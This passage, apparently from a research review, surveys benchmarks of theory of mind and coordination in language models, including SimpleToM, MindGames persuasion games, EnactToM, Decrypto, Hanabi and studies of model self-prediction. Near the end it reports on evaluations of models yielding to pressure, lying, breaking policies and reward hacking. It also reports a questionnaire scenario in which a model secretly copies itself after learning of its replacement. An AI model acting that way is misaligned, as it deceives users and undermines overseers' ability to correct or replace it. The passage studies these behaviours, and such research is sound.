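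### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A belief can also drop out of a model's reasoning before the model has to act at all. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check every one. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two possible answers:

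1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid. Was that reasonable?

The third question depends on the second, and the second on the first. The researchers have since added newer models to the paper, up to GPT-5. The table shows accuracy on each question for six of the 21 models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
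| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always identified that characters like Mary didn't know about a problem such as the mould, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that they would act as if they did. When asked whether the character's action was reasonable, most models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. They called Mary's purchase unreasonable, apparently because they had information about the mould that she lacked. A model could also have taken "reasonable" to mean "turned out well", but people answered the three questions more consistently.

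The awareness scores may overstate the models' ability, because the stories include no true-belief controls. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100% on the first question. Some of the gap between the columns could therefore come from a tendency to answer "not aware", which would raise scores on the first question but not on the others.

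Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question can help it answer the behaviour and judgement questions. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's answer into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and asking the model to think step by step helped less than the reminder in most cases. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake. The researchers tried these remedies on only three models, all from 2024, so it is unknown how much a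 reminder would help GPT-5.

### Changing a mind by talking

An agent sometimes acts on what it thinks another agent believes by trying to change those beliefs. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used a persuasion game called MindGames to test what they call "planning theory of mind", the ability to plan how to change another agent's mental states so that it acts as one wants.

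The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine facts about these effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers C. If it learned all four, it would prefer B. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and not too much else. The target is a program that believes whatever it is told and truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and preferences, but never volunteers information.

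In a persuasion game, when persuaders could see what their target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. When they could not see this, people succeeded 29% of the time, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, whose success rate was not reliably above the 10% that the researchers set as chance. The model seldom asked the questions it needed to ask. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people.

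Moore and colleagues then tried three changes to the task. Hinting that it might help to ask questions did not raise o1-preview's success rate. Showing it an example of a successful game raised the rate to about 60%, and making it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing raised it to about 80%. Each variant had only 20 games, but the results suggest that o1-preview could win once something prompted it to find out what the target knew and wanted. The people's low scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because many never persuaded the target and the researchers suspect that these participants had not fully understood the instructions.

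*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, o3, which did no better. It succeeded in 65% of persuasion games when it could see the target's mental states and 6% when it couldn't. When they were hidden, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people disclosed 2.5 and asked more questions. The researchers think that o3 links mental states to behaviour by association and lacks a causal model of them. They acknowledge that weak planning, limited working memory or an unusually uncooperative target could produce the same scores.

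When people took the target's place, o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did, and the difference was significant when o3 could see what the target knew and valued. People respond to rhetoric and volunteer information, so a persuader can succeed with them without working out what they believe. An agent's success with human users is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with another program that answers only the questions it is asked.

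### Changing a mind by moving things

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) removes conversation from the task. The model must achieve a list of goals by moving people and objects between rooms. For instance, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can do this by taking Anne's role in the Sally-Anne story. It could bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

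The 600 tasks were set in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 solved about 80% of them and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. The 40 participants each passed two practice tasks, then did 15 tasks using a visual click-and-drag interface.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about a story in which the goals had already been achieved. A model passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

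| Model | Answered the questions | Achieved the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The first three models could usually say what everyone believed but often failed to bring those beliefs about through their actions. GPT-5 was slightly worse than them at answering questions about beliefs but far better at acting to create them. Most models, like people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, because a true belief only requires that someone sees what happened. Agents on a shared project also usually need true beliefs from one another.

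The researchers describe GPT-5 as less robust than people because its success rate varied more across settings, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5's success rates in the five settings had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. With 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of around 4 points, so GPT-5's variation may be mostly noise and people's may be low by chance.

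### Why stating and acting come apart

One explanation is that a model computes its predictions and its choices separately. The small DeepSeek model is good evidence for this, because it played far better than it would have by acting on its own predictions, so it must have based its choices on something else. GPT-5's results in the belief-changing tasks also support this explanation. It failed to achieve the goals in 90 of the 440 false-belief tasks, and it also failed the questions in 28 of those 90. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the overlap would be about 21. However, careless slips in both formats would produce a similar overlap. Running each task several times would show whether GPT-5 consistently solves some tasks in only one format.

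Poor exploration cannot explain the rock-paper-scissors results, because the model sees its partner's move after every round, whatever it plays. Poor exploration is the best explanation for the MindGames results, because the persuader has no information about the target until it asks. The same model that failed when the target's mental state was hidden did well when the game revealed that state or pushed the model to ask about it.

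Weak planning could explain the failures on tasks where nothing is hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models had all the information they needed about who would see what, but had to find a sequence of moves that met every goal at once. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar problem in the scheduling tasks from Yin and colleagues. It reported every agent's beliefs correctly but still missed many of the best schedules. SimpleToM requires neither exploration nor planning. The models there seem to have had the relevant belief available but not used it, which is why a reminder could help so much.

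### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between stating a belief and acting on it has narrowed most where the model has all the information and has to choose well. Models from 2023 could not reliably beat a partner that always played rock, but by late 2025 the best models did better than people did against much subtler opponents. In the belief-changing tasks, GPT-5 performed as well when it had to act as when it had to answer questions.

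On SimpleToM's behaviour question, o1 and GPT-5 both scored well below the older o1-preview. Giving o1 more time to reason raised its score by only about a point. Models that are better in general evidently don't always consider what another agent knows when the question doesn't mention it.

Progress is least evident when the model has to find out what the other agent believes. With a hidden target, o3 did no better than o1-preview, and GPT-5.4 still estimated its opponents' beliefs poorly from their moves. Models released since then may do better, but software agents will often face this harder task. For example, Agent B has no reason to mention that it still has the old path in its notes, so Agent A would have to think to ask.

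## Tests in which models must coordinate with other models

In most of the tests described so far, a model had to understand a simple program or a character in a story. When the other agent is also a language model, each has to understand the other, and a mistake by either can make both fail.

In some tests with several agents, the model only observes. In *ToM-SSI*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling (2025) use text and images to present groups of up to four agents who move around, talk and sometimes obstruct one another. They report that models do badly at following several agents' mental states at once. MuMA-ToM, which Haojun Shi and colleagues published in the same year, also combines text with other media. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) class MuMA-ToM with the tests that only ask a model what others believe. A model could do well on such tests and still be a poor partner,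 since models that can state what another agent believes often fail to act on it. In the tests in the rest of this section, the model is one of the players.

### One word out of four

The simplest of these tests, the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task (EAST), takes a single move. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues developed it at Google and describe it in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026). A Schelling point is a choice that two people who cannot talk to each other both make because each expects the other to find it obvious.

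In one game, the first player is a tailor and the second is a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and they win only if they pick the same one. "Fabric" belongs to the tailor's profession and "scalpel" to the surgeon's, while "stitches" has a looser link to both and "bicycle" has nothing to do with either. The players don't know the list was built this way. The best choice depends on what they know about each other.

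| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both, and nothing favours "fabric" over "scalpel" |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has only surgery to go on, and the tailor knows it |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It is the only word that doesn't depend on a profession |

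The players also know who knows what. In the second case, the tailor may be drawn to "fabric", but the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. "Stitches" fails too, because only someone who knows both professions would look for a word that links them. That leaves "scalpel". To choose it, the tailor has to set its own point of view aside. The surgeon doesn't have to, and can either reason that the partner will see all this and accommodate, or simply pick the word closest to surgery.

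Fourteen models played ten such scenarios in all three states of knowledge. They played each combination once with each of three prompts. One prompt asked them to answer at once, another to think step by step, and the third to think specifically about what the other player knew and would do. That made 90 games per model and 1,260 in total. In every game, both players were copies of the same model.

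Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in which one or both players knew the other's profession. Most other models missed it in more than half of the games even when both players knew. When only one did, they succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time. In those games, the informed player usually chose its own word or the shared one rather than picking at random. The success rate was still close to chance, because if the surgeon always said "scalpel" and the tailor picked at random, they would match 25% of the time.

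When neither player was informed, nearly every model failed with the first two prompts. With the prompt about the other player's knowledge, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled here without that prompt.

### Where the word game goes wrong

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the written reasoning from the failed games against a list of possible mistakes. When one player was informed, the most common mistakes were about the other player's knowledge, and models rarely got their own knowledge wrong. One model playing the tailor began by stating that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although it had been told the opposite in its instructions.

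When neither player was informed, models most often chose the word for their own profession, as if it would be obvious to a stranger. Many also misstated or ignored what the other player could know. In one game, the tailor assumed that its partner was a tailor too. Failures were rarer when both players were informed, and tended to come from far-fetched associations or invented rules. One model rejected "scalpel" and "stitches" as too obvious, even though the game rewards obvious choices.

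In many games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly. Asking models to reason made them less likely to choose the same unexpected word by accident, but only the most capable models then both chose the expected word more often.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, but it was the only frontier model in the study. The others were a lightweight Gemini model and open models with between 1 and 31 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the best models from other companies would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, and may have found the expected words easily because they were the ones it would think of. Still, its success here is more believable because it was almost perfect at tracking beliefs in the household stories from Yin and colleagues.

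The expected answer is least convincing when neither player is informed about the other. In one scenario, a pianist and a software engineer choose between "sonata", "Python", "keyboard" and "umbrella". The researchers expect "umbrella", but a sensible player could pick "keyboard" because it is the only word related to two of the others. Nobody has yet tested people on the game, so it is unclear how obvious the expected words are. A pianist who picks "sonata" is still making a mistake, since a partner who knows nothing about the pianist has no reason to choose it.

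### Household tasks with private information

EnactToM, the test from Juneja and colleagues, is much closer to real work. It has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, most of them for three agents. The agents might have to open a fridge and put a picture frame on a particular cabinet. Each agent has private information, such as where an object is or where it has to go. Each also has rooms it cannot enter and a limit on how many messages it can send, and 57% of the tasks restrict who can message whom.

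The researchers describe what agents need to know with an operator, K. In a slightly simplified notation,

K(A, φ)

means that agent A knows the fact φ, because A has seen it or someone has told A. The operator can be nested:

K(A, K(B, φ))

means that A knows that B knows φ. Suppose B opens a cabinet in a room that A cannot enter. B then knows that it is open, but A does not know that B knows until a message arrives, perhaps through a third agent. The tasks go up to three levels. At the first level, which covers 112 of the 300 tasks, an agent only has to learn a fact itself, so no reasoning about another agent's beliefs is formally necessary.

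An AI coding agent wrote the tasks, so the researchers needed to check that each one had a solution. Their software turns every statement about knowledge into a fact that is either true or false. It then adds actions for seeing something and telling another agent about it, and gives each agent one token for each message it may send. A standard planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If it finds one, the task is solvable within the message limits, at least for a planner that can see everything.

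Agents also attempted each task with all private information revealed to everyone, and the researchers rejected any task the agents failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. The remaining tasks should be difficult because the information is split among the agents, rather than because the agents struggle with basic steps such as finding an object.

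A run succeeds if the household ends up in the right physical state. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what the others know, such as what another agent would report about a cabinet. The researchers ran each task three times. Their main measure counts a task as a success only if all three runs succeed, because coordinating in one run out of three is probably luck.

EnactToM has a standard and a hard set of tasks. On the hard set, all seven models scored 0.0% on the main measure, but they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions correctly. The table shows the average over single runs, taken from the paper and the EnactToM project page.

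| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

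The last three models did not complete all their runs, and the researchers counted the missing runs as failures, so these models' scores are probably too low.

### How much the zero means

The 0.0% and 45.0% are not directly comparable, because the first counts only tasks that a model solved in all three runs and the second is an average over single runs. On single runs, the models averaged 5.2% on the hard tasks and 45.0% on the questions. When all three runs have to be right, the figures are 0.0% and 16.4%. The gap is large either way. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000 if its runs were independent, so the 0.0% adds almost no information to the 5.2%.

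The table also seems to cover fewer tasks than the 150 per set that Juneja and colleagues report. Gemini Pro solved 62.5% of the standard tasks at least once, which would be 93.75 tasks out of 150. All the overall percentages for tasks solved at least once fit a total of 40 tasks, and the error margins fit 120 runs, or three per task. A score of zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

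The researchers designed the tasks so that current models would fail. They gave the coding agent examples of earlier tasks, most of which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek v3.2 had failed (80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard set). They also accepted a new task only if the model they tried it on failed with private information and succeeded with full information. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the design. No Gemini model was used to pick the examples, which may have helped the Gemini models on the standard set.

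This process did not select for difficult questions, and question scores more than doubled between the standard set and the hard one. On the standard set, the seven models averaged almost the same on the tasks (18.7%) as on the questions (19.1%), and both Gemini models scored higher on the tasks. The paper's claim that models can report what their partners know but cannot use it therefore holds only for the hard set, and the size of the gap there depends on how easy the questions happen to be.

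Models could solve the hard tasks when every agent knew everything, so the trouble starts when agents have to work out who needs which fact. Consistent with this, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5% when the researchers included coordination instructions in the private information.

They also read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to coordination failures. In one, three agents had to put a picture frame on a cabinet in the kitchen. The first agent knew that it was cabinet 43 but couldn't enter the kitchen. The second knew where the frame was. The first agent spent its early turns looking for objects and opening a chest of drawers, without telling anyone about the cabinet. On turn 5, the second agent guessed and told the third to put the frame on cabinet 40, which it did on turn 10. The first agent didn't send the right number until turn 16, when the run was nearly over, and apparently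 never considered that its partners would have to guess without it.

Seven of the 40 failures were like this one. In four others, agents wasted scarce messages, for example by writing to someone they could not reach. Some agents asked a partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter. Some tasks also gave agents private goals. In these, some agents announced their goals at once, which made the goals easy to block, and others damaged the shared plan to achieve their own goals.

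The largest category with a published count is less convincing. In eight cases, an agent did its physical job but didn't make sure a teammate knew about it. In one of them, an agent opened the fridge and never mentioned it. That is poor teamwork, but runs are scored only on the physical state of the house, so something else must also have gone wrong for these runs to fail.

### Hints for one listener and not another

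In EnactToM, an agent usually helps its team by sharing what it knows. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game Decrypto for language models. This game also requires a player to keep information from an opponent.

Alice and Bob are a team and share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three digits and gives one hint for each digit. Bob and Eve each try to work out the code from the hints. Eve doesn't know the keywords but has seen the hints and codes from earlier turns. The team loses if Bob is wrong twice or Eve is right twice, and wins if it survives eight turns.

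The researchers' own example for the code 4-1-3 uses the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A plane in geometry has two dimensions, programmers both "clone" and "star" projects on the website GitHub, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". These hints are good only if Bob knows some mathematics, programming and rock music, so Alice has to consider what he knows as well as what Eve has seen.

To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played as Alice and Bob against a Llama model playing Eve, then replayed the games with a model in Bob's place, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses. The human Bobs made 11 mistakes out of a possible 20 and won 40% of their games. Claude 3.7, with extended thinking, made 12.7 mistakes on average over three attempts and won 17%. GPT-4o made 17.3 and won 3%. Claude may have read the hints about as well as people did,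 since ten games is a small sample, but the other models were clearly worse. These models are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

After Alice gave her hints, the researchers also stopped the game and asked Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve was right on about 52% of turns. Every model tested except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would be right nearly every time, even on the first turn, when she has no earlier hints and can only guess among 24 codes. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. They seem to have assumed that Eve knew what they knew.

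If the models expected Eve to find the code, they should have chosen different hints. They may have produced the hints and the prediction without using one to inform the other. Llama predicted more sensibly how often Eve would succeed, but it was worse than the others at predicting her exact guess.

A second experiment adapts the Smarties test. Eve guesses the four keywords, learns the real ones, and then says what another interceptor who had not seen them would have guessed. Most models correctly predicted that the other interceptor would not name the real keywords. The researchers' stricter standard requires a model to repeat its own earlier guess, which no model did more than 10% of the time. That standard seems too strict, because two interceptors with the same hints could reasonably guess different words.

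### Hanabi

Researchers have used the card game Hanabi to study cooperation between programs since well before language models could play it. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

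Players can combine their hints. If the fourth player holds a green 2 that the team needs, the second player can point out the 2s and the third can point out the green cards. The fourth player then knows which card is the green 2. This works only if the third player understands why the second gave that hint and what the fourth still needs to know.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in teams of two to five copies. Each model played 40 games with each of the two main prompts. The richer prompt included what each player could deduce about their own cards from the hints so far, as worked out by the game software. With this prompt, the best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced people score about 18 to 23, and specialised programs can exceed 23. The models were at about the level of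 the bottom quarter of over 80,000 human games recorded on BoardGameGeek.

The researchers then stopped giving the four best models the software's deductions, so each model had to keep its own notes on what every player knew and update them each turn. o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. In a separate check on five-player games, o4-mini graded the notes from 0 to 1 against the software's record. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's own scored 0.25. Inaccurate notes probably explain part of the loss, but keeping notes of any kind over 60 or more turns is also hard.

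Hanabi scores depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 points in two-player games on an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. A low score in one study is therefore weak evidence that a model can't cooperate.

*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the players' understanding of each other directly. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it also wrote down why, and what it expected the recipient to understand. The recipient wrote down what it thought the hint was for. Another language model graded how well these statements agreed. Across 14 models in five-player games, the game score had a correlation of 0.76 with the recipient's understanding of the hint and 0.58 with the hinter's prediction of that understanding.

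Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's intention matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret yours. With only 14 models, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. More capable models are also likely to be better at both understanding partners and playing Hanabi, so the correlations don't show that understanding a partner causes a higher score. A firmer result is that the models were consistently worse at predicting a partner's interpretation than at interpreting a partner's intention.

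### Copies and unfamiliar partners

Most of these results come from models playing with copies of themselves. EAST and nearly all the Hanabi games work this way, and EnactToM seems to as well, since it reports results for one model at a time. Copies tend to make the same associations and follow the same habits, so they can coordinate without modeling each other.

Older programs show that a program's score with copies of itself can be a misleading guide to how well it coordinates with others. Ramesh and colleagues note that specialised Hanabi programs scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves in two-player games, but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Lupu and colleagues built two simple Decrypto players, each of which chose and interpreted hints using its own measure of how similar words are. When the hint-giver and guesser used the same measure, the guesser always understood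 the hints. When they used different measures and the hint-giver chose from a wide range of words, most games ended in misunderstanding. For example, "oil" was among the 50 words closest to "fire" by one measure, but not among the closest thousand by the other.

Language models have not shown such a collapse so far. In Decrypto, teams of two different language models did about as well as teams of copies of one model, and the result depended mainly on how strong Bob was. In Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues tried one mixture, a single Grok-3-mini in a team of o4-mini models. When the models kept their own notes, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, the single Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, although it took only one turn in five.

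This is encouraging for agents from different companies that have to work together, but the evidence comes from four older language models in one game and a single pair in the other. The models may also have coordinated well because they learned from largely the same text rather than because they adapted to each other. One result from Decrypto fits that explanation. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was the best of the four when its partners were language models, but it did worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B at interpreting hints from people.

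## Predicting a machine instead of a person

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that researchers in human-computer interaction have long wanted to give programs a theory of mind so that the programs can anticipate how users will react. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, much of it about other people. An agent could therefore be good at judging what a person believes and still mispredict another agent.

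### How a target agent differs from Sally

In the Sally-Anne false-belief test, Sally remembers where she put her marble, and there is only one Sally. A language-model agent may forget what it did, and several copies of it may be running at once. If compaction, which summarizes the agent's earlier context to save space, drops the latest event but keeps earlier ones, the agent can return to an outdated belief even though nothing in the project has changed. Characters in test stories rarely forget in this way.

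"B" may also be several running copies. Suppose a developer starts five copies with the same instructions. Each then has its own context, so if A tells one copy that the configuration file has moved, the other four still have the old path. A has to remember which copy it told, although all five share a name and habits.

A prompt can also change an agent's behaviour in ways the agent itself fails to predict. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple maths problem, which both solved. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini in all ten. But when the researchers showed each model the two versions and asked whether its answer would change, both answered no.

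In another of their examples, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest item in a list and to introduce helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Claude predicted that it would write the function without a loop, but all five programs it produced from that prompt contained one.

Machines are easier to study than people in one respect. Researchers can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times and vary one detail at a time, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Agent A, trying to predict agent B in the middle of a job, can seldom do this because it doesn't have B's context, and B might act before A had finished running copies of it. A usually has to rely on what it already knows about agents like B.

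### Instructions for a copy that needed none

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, tested what a model assumes about a copy of itself. They showed GPT-4-Turbo the "strange stories" test, which tests understanding of why characters lie, joke or bluff. They told it that another instance was about to take the test, and asked it to write extra instructions only if that instance would benefit from them. In half the requests, they added that this instance was a clone.

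GPT-4-Turbo wrote long instructions in all 250 trials, whether or not the prompt said that the test-taker was a clone. The instructions averaged about 3,000 characters and were about 130 characters longer when the prompt mentioned a clone. They gave general advice, such as to consider the context, to remember that characters may hold different beliefs, and to watch for deception. Another instance, acting as a referee, also predicted that the instructions would help, but the copies scored almost perfectly without any help.

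Mukherjee and Chang argue that a copy already knows everything the model could tell it, so the instructions were redundant and GPT-4-Turbo failed to understand its copy. But a prompt can help a model that already has the relevant knowledge, as reminders did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SimpleToM. The instructions in their experiment were useless only because the copies already scored near the top of the scale, and GPT-4-Turbo would have had to predict its own score to know that.

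Habit could also explain the result. Companies train chat models to be helpful, and a request to consider whether someone would benefit from instructions encourages the model to write some. The experiment cannot separate this habit from a mistaken belief about the copy, because "no instructions" was the right answer every time. It needed an equivalent of a true-belief control, such as a condition in which the test-taker's prompt left out a necessary rule. A model that understood its copies would write instructions only in that condition. The researchers could also have asked GPT-4-Turbo to predict the copy's score with and without help.

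### A general picture of AI agents

A better test of what models know about machines is to have them predict measured behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. It tested nine models from six companies, and ran the three strongest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries.

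Each evaluation covers many situations. In one evaluation, the situations are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The model then predicted its own rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it abandons correct answers more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject and scored zero.

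The table compares several ways of predicting a model's behaviour. The last column covers one of the nine evaluations, which tests whether a tool-using agent breaks the policy it is supposed to follow.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Agentic policy test |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.11 |
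| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | +0.28 | −0.09 |
| An outside model that has seen the target's record in other situations | +0.28 to +0.30 | −0.12 to +0.04 |
| The average of what other models predict about themselves | +0.35 | +0.24 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | −0.09 |

Models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance, but a model with knowledge of its own tendencies should have done clearly better on questions about itself. Each model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe a typical AI assistant, which they could have learned about from text. The three strongest models showed no clear improvement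 in self-knowledge, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small one.

An agent can use the average behaviour of other models to predict a target model when models resemble one another. That average had a correlation of +0.83 with a target's accuracy across academic subjects, because models tend to do badly in the same subjects. The correlation was +0.89 for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The average was useless on the agentic policy test, which is the test most like the work that agents do together. Only an estimated 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across subjects is specific to the model, compared with about 97% for policy violations.

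The 97% is an upper bound on what anyone could know about the particular model, since some of that variation may be impossible to predict. On the agentic tests, the task was harder because the predictor saw only the opening of a long interaction. The outside model that read the target's record was Claude Sonnet 4, which is much older than some of the models it was predicting, and a newer model might predict better from the same record. Sonnet 4 still did better than the targets did when they read their own records (+0.28 against +0.19).

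Models from different developers also differ in how they treat a partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games and found that each developer's models had a recognisable strategic profile. The models played alike in competition but differed in cooperation. If this holds outside such games, an agent that relies on a general idea of how AI agents behave will predict a rival more accurately than a teammate.

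Another drawback of asking B how it would behave is that Agent A would get a more flattering forecast than if it asked how agents like B tend to behave. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models that had read only a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains why a model's answer about a hypothetical case may not match what an agent built on that model does. A questionnaire might state that the model has found an email announcing its replacement, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would receive the same email among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a list of files. It would have to notice the email and work out what it meant, and could then act through any of its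 tools instead of choosing between two answers. It would also see the result of each step before taking the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider their evidence preliminary, and how far answers and actions differ is still unknown.

### Whether a model can predict its relatives

If a model had special access to its own workings, an agent could use that access to predict others that run on the same model. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. They found that each model predicted itself better than other models did after training on the same facts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the group's standard for introspection as a predictive advantage over an equally informed outside model.

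Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suspected that similarity could explain models' advantage in predicting themselves, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences is better English, then compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and every other model assigned to the sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no additional advantage in predicting themselves. Closely related models, such as two versions trained from different random starting points, predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves.

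Zeng and colleagues found that capability matters too. After similar training, a Qwen model was better than Llama at predicting when changes to a prompt would alter Llama's answers. But in another pairing, of Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more consistent advantage for self-explanations. An observer predicted a model's behaviour better after reading that model's explanation of its own answers than after reading another model's explanation of them, even if the other model was stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier results as showing that models do predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they can draw on concepts they learned in training, but that they need not be aware of how they process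 anything. This interpretation fits most of the evidence here.

Agent A should therefore have some advantage in predicting B if both run on the same model or close relatives, at least when both see the same text. They usually see different text, though, and if A simulates B starting from A's own context, the simulation will predict what A would do.

### Telling a model who its opponent is

Several experiments have varied what a model is told about the other player. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which every player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down. Perfectly rational players who expect the others to be perfectly rational all choose 0.

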